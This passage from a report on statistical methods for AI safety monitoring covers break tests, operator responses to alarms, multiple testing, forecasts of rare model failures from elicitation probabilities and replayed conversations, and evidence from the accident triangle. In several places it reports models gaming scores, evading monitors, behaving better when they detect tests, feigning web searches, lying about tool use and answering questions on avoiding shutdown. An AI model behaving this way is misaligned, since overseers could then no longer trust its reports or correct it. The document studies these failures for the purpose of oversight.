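New uses and new reporting rules have similar effects. An agent that summarised documents last year may handle payments now. When a law makes more events reportable, an analyst can restrict the series to events that were reportable under both the old and new rules. The meaning of a reading can also change even if the monitor stays the same. Frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), so the same alert rate may indicate more danger than it used to.

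One way to check whether an indicator's effect has changed is to estimate it in a moving window, such as the latest 24 months. The estimates will vary even if the effect stays the same, so only a large and lasting shift would be convincing. With 24 severe events and a true twofold effect, a typical 95% confidence interval runs from 0.9-fold to 4.7-fold.

A *break test* asks directly whether the relationship changed at a given date:

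log(expected severe events) = a + bX + cD + dXD + log(exposure)

D is 0 before the date and 1 after it. A nonzero c means that severe events became more or less frequent in general, and a nonzero d means that the indicator's effect changed. It takes about 280 severe events to detect that an indicator that used to double the rate no longer has any effect, four times as many as it takes to detect the doubling. If the analyst also searches for the date, she needs a stricter cutoff. When she searches the middle 70% of the record, the squared z-statistic for a single coefficient must exceed about 8.7 instead of 3.84.

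Changes in the overall level are easier to find. *Simulation-based power and sample size calculation for designing interrupted time series analyses* simulated health policies that alter a series of counts. The chance of detecting one moderate effect was 22% with 32 periods, 50% with 48 and 90% with 64. Failing to find a break in a short record therefore doesn't show that there was none. The analyst should mark every model release and rule change in advance, report results with and without the older data, and distrust any finding that depends on the oldest data.

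### When people act on warnings

Operators' responses can completely hide an indicator's value, because an alarm looks false when operators prevent the disaster it warned of. Suppose the risk of a severe event doubles when an indicator is high, and operators respond to high readings in a way that halves that risk. Severe events are then equally frequent after high and low readings, so the indicator appears worthless. If the response cuts the risk by more than half, weeks after high readings look safer than other weeks.

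The strong alarm in the previous section would also appear less accurate. It preceded 90 of 100 severe events. If operators acted on every alarm and prevented 90% of the severe events that would have followed, nine of those events would remain, along with the ten that came without an alarm. The hit rate would fall from 90% to 47%, and precision from 8% to less than 1%. A manager who saw only these figures might switch the alarm off.

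If operators log their responses, an analyst can compare alarms that led to a response with those that did not. This comparison is probably biased, because operators respond to the alarms that worry them most. Investigators can sometimes establish what would have happened without a response, such as by letting a paused agent continue in an isolated copy of its environment.

A staggered introduction is more reliable. The company introduces the response at different sites on different dates, in random order, and compares sites that already have it with sites still waiting for it. This assumes that the response at one site does not affect the others.

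Randomising the response to individual alarms gives the clearest answer. For example, half the alarms could trigger an immediate pause and the other half closer supervision. The second group shows how often harm follows a warning without a pause, and the difference between the groups shows the effect of pausing. But if severe events follow 8% of alarms without a pause and 0.8% with one, the experiment needs about 126 alarms in each group for 80% power. The group without a pause would then have about ten severe events, which is unacceptable if people could die. Randomisation is easier to defend for alarms near the cutoff, where the operator is unsure whether a pause is justified.

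Tests in simulated environments avoid real harm. Srivastava suggests comparing how often a failure leads to harm with a control switched on and off in otherwise identical tests. In an invented example, harm follows 12 of 40 failures without the control and 1 of 80 with it. The ratio of the harm rate with the control to the rate without it is 0.04, but dividing the upper bound on the first rate by the lower bound on the second gives 0.41. The result carries over to deployment only if the simulation is realistic.

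### When the indicator becomes a target

An indicator can also stop working because someone benefits from a good reading. If a manager's bonus depends on having few near misses, the count may fall because staff prevent near misses or because they stop reporting them. Zhao and colleagues argue against extrapolating a falling rate of disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from an autonomous car, to support a safety claim. A company can lower that rate by improving its cars, but also by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over.

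The same applies to AI models. A developer that trains a model to trigger fewer alerts may teach it to behave better, or to misbehave in ways that the monitor misses. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports on tests by the security company Gray Swan, in which models pursued scores at the expense of the task at rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results make it hard to assume that an indicator remains accurate once models are rewarded for doing well on it, although the tests did not measure whether any particular warning indicator lost its predictive value.

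The break test above can check for this, with D as the date the reward began. It will usually lack statistical power, so it is better to keep a second measure that nobody is paid or trained to improve, such as an audit of randomly chosen conversations. If reported near misses fall by three-quarters but the audits find as many problems as before, people are probably reporting less. Developers can also keep some monitors out of training.

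### Trying many indicators

An analyst who tries 10 indicators at 4 lags and 3 quantiles runs 120 tests. If none of the indicators predicts severe outcomes, she should still expect six false positives at a 5% error rate.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the error rate by the number of tests, so each p-value must be below 0.05 / 120, or about 0.0004. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5% even if the tests are correlated, but it requires more data. For the example indicator that doubles the rate, the number of severe events needed rises from 68 to 168, which would take 14 years to collect at one a month.

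The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is more lenient. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × rank / 120, and accepts that result and all those ranked before it. On average, at most 5% of the accepted results will be false, provided the tests are independent or positively related. This suits a first search for indicators worth further study, but the stricter rule is better for a company about to rely on one alarm.

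Neighbouring lags and quantiles give similar results, so a Bonferroni correction is often stricter than necessary. The analyst can instead shift all the indicator series in time by the same random amount relative to the outcomes, moving the weeks that drop off the end to the start. This breaks any real link between indicators and outcomes but mostly preserves the persistence of each series. The analyst repeats the whole search for many random shifts, saves the strongest result from each, and accepts an original result only if it is stronger than 95% of the saved ones. The method needs stationary data that cover a period much longer than the lags.

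Every correction for multiple testing depends on a complete count of what the analyst tried, including thresholds, definitions of severity and subsets of systems that she later dropped. It is simpler to choose one indicator, one lag and one quantile in advance and label everything else exploratory.

### Whether to publish a tail figure

Because there is so little data, some evaluators prefer not to give a figure for extreme losses. Srivastava would report a high quantile or expected shortfall only where someone can defend a loss distribution. Otherwise, evaluators should describe severe but plausible scenarios without assigning them probabilities, and give bounds like the one for clean records.

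The case for this is strong when there are few exceedances. With ten exceedances and a true shape ξ of 0.25, a 95% confidence interval for the shape runs from about −0.5 to 1. An excess of ten times the scale is impossible if the shape is −0.5, but happens in one exceedance out of eleven if it is 1. A single figure from the middle of that range looks like a measurement but mostly reflects the choice of model, and people may use it to justify a deployment.

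The counterargument is that decisions need some estimate. An insurer has to quote a premium for driverless cars before many serious claims have arrived. An operator deciding whether to pause a system has to weigh the chance of harm against the losses from pausing, and will rely on an unstated estimate if nobody supplies one. Withholding the figure can also favour whoever wants to deploy, since an unmeasured risk is easy to treat as zero. Srivastava tries to prevent this with a rule against deployment while a claim about a severe consequence remains unresolved.

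A range of estimates is often enough to decide whether to pause. In the earlier example with a $20,000 pause and a $1 million disaster, the cutoff for pausing was a disaster probability of about 2%. If the defensible range is 3% to 20%, the operator should pause, and a more precise estimate would not change that. A range of 0.1% to 20% includes the cutoff, so the data do not determine the decision. Evaluators should then publish the range and the assumptions behind it, and whoever is accountable for the system must decide how much unmeasured risk to accept.

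## Forecasting rare model failures from test results

A developer about to release a new model has no record of severe outcomes for it, so she cannot run any of the tests described so far. But she can send the model the same query thousands of times. Since 2025, several groups have used such experiments to forecast how often a model will misbehave after release. These forecasts do not cover how often the misbehaviour will lead to harm. A model that gives out dangerous instructions has failed, but nobody gets hurt unless the person who asked acts on them and succeeds.

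Rare failures are hard to forecast because test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If one query in 100,000 triggers a behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries has a 99% chance of containing no such query.

### Elicitation probabilities

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the fact that a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a query it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. A query's *elicitation probability* is the probability that the model produces a given behaviour in response to it. Suppose a model refuses two queries in a test, one with an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other with one in a trillion. Neither adds to the count of failures, although the first is far more worrying.

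From these probabilities Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities:

- the *worst-query risk*, which is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries that users will send;
- the *behaviour frequency*, which is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.5;
- the *aggregate risk*, which is the chance that at least one of the n queries produces the behaviour when users send each of them once.

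The aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities. All three quantities depend mainly on the few most dangerous queries, which a small test set probably lacks. Forecasting them therefore requires estimating a very high quantile of the elicitation probabilities from a sample that doesn't reach it.

### Extending a straight line

The method has five steps.

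1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher score means that the query is closer to causing a failure.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note how rare each one is. The highest of 1,000 scores is roughly a 1-in-1,000 score, the second highest 1 in 500, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line by ordinary least squares: log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = aψ + b.
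5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score, and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the top 1-in-1,000 query has a probability of 10⁻⁴. For simplicity, the line below goes through just these two points.

| Rarity of the query | −log p | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 13.82 | −2.63 | 0.000001 |
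| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 9.21 | −2.22 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 6.14 | −1.81 | 0.0022 |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 4.09 | −1.41 | 0.017 |

The score rises by 0.41 with every tenfold increase in rarity, which means −log p is divided by 1.5 each time. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries should therefore succeed about once in 60 attempts, even though no query in the test succeeded more than once in 10,000. The double logarithm keeps the forecast probability below 1. Extending a straight line through log p would instead multiply the probability by 100 with each tenfold increase, so it would reach 1 at the last row and exceed 1 after that.

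The same line gives the other two quantities. It implies that about one query in 2.6 million would produce the behaviour at least 10% of the time, and one in 2.4 billion at least half the time. If the line also describes the less dangerous queries, the aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is about 10%, six times the risk from the worst query alone. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that the aggregate risk can be high even when no single query is likely to produce the behaviour.

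However, small errors in the test results lead to larger errors in the forecast. If the 1-in-1,000 query had an elicitation probability about three times as high, the forecast for the 1-in-100,000 query would be 0.064 instead of 0.017. If it were a third as high, the forecast would be 0.003. Fitting the forecast to ten points reduces this sensitivity but does not remove it.

A straight line means the scores have a generalised Pareto tail with a shape parameter of 0. Extreme value theory makes this plausible but does not guarantee it. Jones and colleagues argue for it by analogy with the regular improvement of language models as developers train them for longer. This analogy is only a heuristic, so the case for the method depends on whether its forecasts are accurate.

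### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous substances, ten chemical and nine biological. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual safeguards wrote 100,000 queries meant to extract the information. The researchers measured how likely four Anthropic models were to respond to each query with one fixed sentence containing it. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, then compared the forecasts with the highest probability measured among the remaining queries.

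The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the test scores, which is equivalent to a log-normal distribution for −log p. It uses every query, whereas the straight line uses only the top ten. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the line and 2.4 (about 250) for the baseline. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the baseline in 72%. The difference in underestimates is arguably more important than the difference in average error, because a developer who underestimates the risk could release a dangerous model.

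An average error of a factor of 50 is large, and the individual errors varied widely. About 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, so the rest must have been off by a factor of well over 100 on average. The absolute errors were small, below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny.

The size of the test set made a clear difference. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude.

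| Method and test size | 10,000 deployment queries | 50,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 100 test queries | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| Straight line, 1,000 test queries | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Log-normal, 100 test queries | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Log-normal, 1,000 test queries | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

With 100 test queries, the line did no better than the baseline at the smallest deployment size. The ten highest of 100 scores are the top 10%, which is a large share to treat as a tail. The last column is less reliable than the others because 100,000 queries are enough for only one deployment set of 90,000 per substance and model.

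The line's advantage was larger for the other two quantities. Its average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude for the behaviour frequency, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the baseline, and 1.3 for the aggregate risk, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

Calculating the probability of one fixed sentence takes little compute, but that probability excludes every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled at least 100 full responses per query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for a forecast that assumed the highest probability in the test set would remain the highest. This experiment involved larger probabilities and a shorter extrapolation, to at most 10,000 queries, so the two experiments are not directly comparable. Counting key terms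 also doesn't measure harm directly, because a response can contain the right term and still be useless to someone trying to make a weapon.

The researchers also forecast misaligned choices in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, with 100,000 different instructions describing the assistant's role. When no instruction in the test had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, the forecasts had an average error of 0.14 in probability, a small improvement on the baseline's 0.18. Multiple-choice answers may also be weak evidence of what a model would do as an agent.

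The most important assumption is that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. It held in these experiments because one model wrote all the queries from the same prompt and the researchers split them at random. It may not hold with real attackers, who look at what failed and try something else. The deployments were also no more than a thousand times larger than the tests, and the forecasts came without uncertainty estimates. Nobody has checked whether the forecasts remain accurate when extrapolated to a billion queries.

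### Sampling the same prompt many times

A simpler forecast multiplies a failure rate by the number of queries:

expected failures = queries × failure rate.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, repeatedly sampled responses from four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. He used 90 prompts from a safety benchmark, covering 18 risk categories. With three responses per prompt, which is close to standard practice, the models scored between 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. With 100 responses per prompt, every model failed at least once on more of the prompts, and models that had scored similarly with three responses differed more.

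The result depends heavily on what counts as a failure. The table gives expected failures per 100,000 queries for two of the models.

| Definition of failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS-20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.2 |
| Also counting other failures to refuse | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.4 |
| Also counting gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.5 |

Gibberish rarely injures anyone, so the first definition, which counts harmful text, is more useful to a developer worried about severe outcomes. However, it doesn't measure whether the text caused any harm.

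The figures apply only to traffic consisting of prompts like those in the benchmark. If only one real query in a thousand is of that kind, Gemma's 5,361 harmful responses per 100,000 queries would fall to about five. Each model produced 9,000 responses, but to only 90 prompts, so the rates could be quite different for another 90. Broadwater also warns that his model treats responses as independent. The expected number of failures is the same without that assumption, but the actual number is much harder to predict if failures come in bursts.

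This kind of sampling can't measure rare failures. By the rule of three, a prompt with no failure in 100 attempts could still have a failure rate as high as 3%. He found that estimates stabilised after 20 to 50 samples per prompt, but that holds for failure rates of several percent, not for one in a million.

### Measuring small probabilities with an unsafe copy

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure rare responses with less computation. It first shows how much ordinary testing misses. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of 313 harmful queries. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses per query, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the queries. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1% to 27%.

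Sampling 10,000 responses to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, which makes refusals less likely. They sample from the copy and then correct for the fact that it misbehaves more often:

estimated probability = average of [P(response in the original model) / P(response in the copy)] × harmful

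where "harmful" is 1 if a judge model rates the response harmful and 0 otherwise. This is *importance sampling*, a standard technique for rare events.

Suppose a query has an elicitation probability of 0.0001. There is a 95% chance that 500 ordinary samples will contain no harmful responses. If the copy responds harmfully half the time, 500 samples from it will contain about 250 harmful responses. Suppose each of these is 5,000 times as likely in the copy as in the original, so it counts as 1/5,000. The 250 responses then add up to 0.05, and dividing by the 500 samples gives 0.0001, which matches the original elicitation probability.

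The estimates matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and estimating probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ took only about 500 samples. If the vector is too strong, the copy's harmful responses are ones the original would almost never give, and the estimate becomes erratic. Angell and colleagues therefore search for the setting that gives the most stable estimates, mix the copy with the original, and sometimes let the original finish a response that the copy began.

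They checked their estimates against brute-force sampling with 10,000 samples per query, which provides little evidence about probabilities far below 10⁻⁴. They also left out queries for which this sampling found no harmful response. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², and the comparison doesn't show whether those are right.

Seemingly harmless changes in wording greatly changed the elicitation probabilities. Another model reworded each of 309 queries 25 times without trying to make it more effective. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's elicitation probability was about 10⁻⁶ with the original wording and 0.19 with the worst rewording. The worst of 25 is an extreme case, but some users of a deployed model will happen to use it. A precise estimate for one query is therefore a poor guide to the risk from its topic.

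Angell and colleagues then forecast the worst case among queries they had not tested. If a share q of queries exceeds some elicitation probability, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 0.001, that is about 10% for 100 queries and 63% for 1,000. Their forecasts from 30% of the reworded queries were close to the results on the other 70%.

This test was easier than Jones and colleagues' because the deployment set was only about 2.3 times as large as the test set, and a random split can put rewordings of one question in both. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outside evaluators can't use it on most frontier models. The experiments used small models answering single questions without extended reasoning, and a judge that can make mistakes. Still, the two methods complement each other, because importance sampling can estimate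 the probabilities of harmful answers in general. The straight line needs these probabilities, but Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of a fixed sentence instead.

### Training models whose failures are easier to forecast

Better measurement does not help if the test set lacks the most dangerous kind of query. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) examined when the straight line gives inaccurate forecasts. They used real prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model began its response with an offensive word. The line underestimated the highest probability in the deployment set for all eleven models they evaluated, compared with the 34% that Jones and colleagues reported for queries written by one model from one template.

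They split the error into three parts. The first is noise from having only ten points, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. This may partly explain why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. The second comes from curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the scores rise faster than a straight line. The third arises when a rare and dangerous kind of query appears in deployment but not in the test, and it always makes the forecast too low. This error resembles Case B, where ordinary flagged weeks contain no information about the loss of 20. No forecasting method can correct for it if the common queries carry no information about the rare ones.

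Schwarzer and Niekum therefore changed the model instead of the forecast. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test set and a large deployment set. They made the forecast from the test set, then adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error on the deployment set.

Training can make a model's failures easier to predict by making them more likely. In an early version without safeguards, the average squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method prevents this by letting a query's score influence training only when the change would lower that score.

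In one experiment, a model played a game in which it must not reveal a password. The researchers made 0.32% of the prompts optimised attacks, so a test set of 44 prompts usually had none and a deployment set of 891 usually had some. The training method being tested cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, making the typical error about eight times smaller. Ordinary safety training cut the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the second experiment, a simple agent navigated a grid with rare traps. The tested method cut the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from just training the agent to perform well. After a further correction to the forecasts, the factors were 52 for the tested method and 26 for performance training.

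On the toxic WildChat prompts, a version that changes the model as little as possible reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. This gain is modest, but it is probably a better guide to what a developer could expect because it comes from real prompts rather than a constructed game.

The password score was based only on the first word of a response, so the model could have learned to reveal the password later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked 8,064 longer responses from a larger model, which leaked the password in 388 before training and none after. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the training needs samples of the dangerous queries, which a developer may not have. The outcomes measured were leaked passwords in a game and offensive first words, which are not severe.

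### Replaying real conversations

The remaining weakness is that the test queries, such as simulated attacks and benchmark prompts, may look nothing like real use. To address this, OpenAI takes conversations that users had with its previous model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. Grader models then count how many responses show misbehavior, and OpenAI uses that rate as its forecast. This method needs no extrapolation, but it can't estimate the rate of failures too rare to appear in the sample.

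Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. They fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 in advance and made those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

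Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, with the model already in use, they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the production results until the next day, so both sets of forecasts were blind to the outcome. After seeing the results, the team corrected two mistakes, and both corrections made the simulation look worse.

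Across the three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times larger. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some kinds of misbehaviour are always common and others always rare. In the published rates for GPT-5.4, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2.

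The naive forecast is the right baseline for the same reason that Granger's comparison starts from past outcomes. The simulation was closer than the naive forecast for 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave no support for an improvement (p = 0.66). Before the corrections, the registered April forecasts looked better, with 12 of 20 categories closer and p = 0.20.

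Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did well where it mattered, giving the better forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. It gave the better forecast in three of the other nine. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and judging forecasts only on the categories that did change puts a forecaster who always predicts no change at a disadvantage, much as judging forecasters only on disasters favours the one who exaggerates.

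The simulation compares more favourably with OpenAI's standard tests. These tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave, and they cover only the nine categories of disallowed content. In the 13 cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the standard tests in 7. Three of the standard tests' six misses were for extremist content, where the tests found no failures in any model and so predicted no change. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and the standard tests in 16. The simulation also gave better estimates of GPT-5.4's rates in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047), although the team had corrected the standard tests' estimates after seeing the outcomes.

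The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, so any remaining difference between the simulated and real rates had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that worked differently. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. If that is right, better engineering could fix much of the problem, whereas changes in what users ask for would be harder to anticipate.

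Replaying real conversations also makes tests harder for models to recognise. Models can often detect traditional tests and may behave better during them, which would make forecasts of their failure rates too low. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with 5.1% of simulated ones and 99% to 100% of those from traditional evaluations.

The method can also reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. An automated review of the simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, and the team knows of no other new kind of misbehaviour in the ChatGPT conversations from that period. One success with a fairly common behaviour is weak evidence that the review would catch a rare one. For GPT-5.4, the team designed the review to detect any new behaviour that occurred in more than about one response in 35,000, assuming that the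 review catches everything that appears at least ten times.

### Frequent misbehaviour and severe harm

Severe outcomes are likely to involve much rarer behaviour. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the selection, as in importance sampling. That would still miss failures that only a new ability makes possible, because old conversations don't include tasks that need it.

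The method also does not forecast how much harm follows. It forecasts the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, which differ greatly in how much harm they could do. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, needless requests for confirmation fell from 45.0 to 17.6 per 100,000 responses, while responses that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2. The combined rate fell by more than half, but if one response of the second kind does more than 16 times as much harm as one of the first, the total harm from the two rose. Forecasting harm would require a weight for each category, based on records of what happened to users afterwards, which the study does not have. It measures only what a grader flagged in the text, and the same grader produced both the forecasts and the rates used to check them. If the grader overlooks a dangerous kind of response, the forecast can match the measured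 rate perfectly without revealing the danger.

The traffic was also relatively low-risk. Williams and colleagues excluded business customers, conversations with attached files and everything from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Medicare breach came from an agent with internet access, which is a very different setting from a chat.

### Public conversations and agents

Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so the team repeated the exercise by replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public dataset from 2023 and 2024. The average error across categories was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Predictions from the public data were correct about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, which is only a little better than chance.

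*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) gives more detail for five OpenAI models and 19 categories. About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, and the correlation was 0.65. Errors were about 37 times larger for six categories involving agents and tools, such as lying about tool results, than for the rest. People rarely used chatbots as agents or with tools in 2023. Grading without access to the model's private reasoning, as an outsider would have to, raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

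Sheahan and Carroll also asked GPT-5.4 to judge responses from 15 models by four developers. For the 11 models that Anthropic researchers had ranked with Petri, a tool that stages artificial conversations to provoke high-stakes misbehaviour, the two rankings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.97. Neither ranking used any record of real harm, and Sheahan and Carroll caution that the match may not mean that everyday lapses reveal which models would fail when the stakes are high. Petri's overall score may itself mostly reflect common failings such as poor refusals or made-up facts, in which case both rankings measure general quality.

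A replayed agent needs something to act on, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 task records from OpenAI employees' use of Codex and had another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a model trying to tell real from simulated records mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they replayed GPT-5.4's tasks through GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. These results show that the simulation is realistic for typical tasks, but they are not yet a test of whether forecasts for a new agent come true.

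OpenAI has since used the method for GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, it found about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol. Grading flags by severity brings the count closer to a measure of harm, but the flags still describe behaviour in a simulation. To find out whether halving the flags halves the damage, a developer would have to compare them with losses in real deployments.

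## Whether minor incidents predict major ones

Most incident reporting rests on the hypothesis that small and large accidents have the same causes, so that counting the small ones gives warning of the large ones. Researchers in other industries have debated this for decades, with far more data on deaths than anyone studying AI has.

The hypothesis that minor incidents predict major ones goes back to Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer. In the 1930s he concluded from about 50,000 incidents that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. This ratio is known as the *accident triangle*, with the major injury at the top. His original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio.

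People use the triangle to support three claims that need different evidence:

- *A fixed ratio*: minor and major accidents occur in constant proportion, so halving the minor ones halves the major ones.
- *A correlation across sites*: workplaces with more minor accidents also have more major ones.
- *Prediction over time*: a rise in minor accidents at a workplace tends to come before a major accident there.

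A regulator deciding which sites to inspect needs only the correlation across sites. A company watching its own alerts needs prediction over time.

### A ratio that changes

The claim that minor and serious incidents occur in a fixed ratio has held up worst. *The efficacy of industrial safety science constructs* (Cooper, 2019) examined British workplace injuries from 1986 to 2018. Injuries that kept people off work for more than a few days fell by 66%, while deaths and major injuries stayed at about 24,000 a year. The number of serious injuries for each minor one rose from 0.13 to 0.35 over the period.

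Part of this change comes from a change in reporting rules. In 2012 the regulator raised the reporting threshold from more than three days off work to more than seven, and the number of reported minor injuries fell by 29,000 within a year. But minor injuries had been declining for most of the period since 1990, so the new threshold cannot explain the whole trend. In American construction, the rate of nonfatal injuries also fell sharply between 2010 and 2021 while the death rate levelled off, according to *The Things That Hurt People Are Not the Same as the Things That Kill People* (2024).

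### Deaths in American mines

The best data on the other two claims come from American mines, which must report a fixed list of dangerous events, such as roof falls and fires, even if nobody gets hurt. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012. It used logistic regression to test whether the number of incidents at a mine in one year predicted a death there in the next. Deaths occurred in 668 mine-years, about one in 300.

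Each odds ratio in the table is the factor by which one more incident multiplies the odds of a death in the following year. The ratios in the last column are adjusted for hours worked and the other types of incident.

| Type of incident | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
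| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

Much of the apparent predictive power came from exposure. Large mines have more incidents of every kind, and doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%. After adjusting for exposure, one more disabling injury would raise a 1 in 300 risk of a death to about 1 in 220, and one more near miss would raise the same 1 in 300 risk to about 1 in 294.

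Yorio and Moore found a clearer pattern when they grouped mines by the total number of lost and restricted days. For the same hours worked, mines with more than 100 such days had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines with none. However, they chose these groups after trying several groupings on the same data, which probably makes the link look stronger than it is.

The mining data therefore support a modest correlation across sites. They are weaker evidence of prediction over time, because the regression mixes differences between mines with changes within each mine and does not adjust for the type of mine. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) reports that roof falls make up 73% of the near misses, so the near-miss count may mostly reflect whether a mine is underground or an open quarry. The regression also leaves out past deaths, so it does not show that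 adding incidents improves a forecast based on past deaths alone, which Granger's definition requires.

When Yorio and Moore used monthly data, no type of incident had an effect. They attribute this to the large number of months with no incidents, which may be right, but the study still provides no evidence of short-term warning. It also counts a disaster as a single event, so the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine, which killed 29 people, has the same weight as an accident that killed one. The study therefore cannot show whether minor incidents predict the size of a disaster.

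*Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020) ran a similar analysis on 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017, testing one type of incident at a time and adjusting for hours worked. Each near miss raised the odds of a death the next year by 3%. Disabling injuries, the strongest predictor in the earlier study, had no significant effect in this one, even though the two studies share seven years of data.

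They also tested whether deaths predict near misses, and found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a death. Greater vigilance could explain the increase. If deaths recur at the same dangerous mines, these extra reports could make near misses seem to predict deaths. Alerts seem to predict harm for the same reason when engineers make a monitor more sensitive after every severe week.

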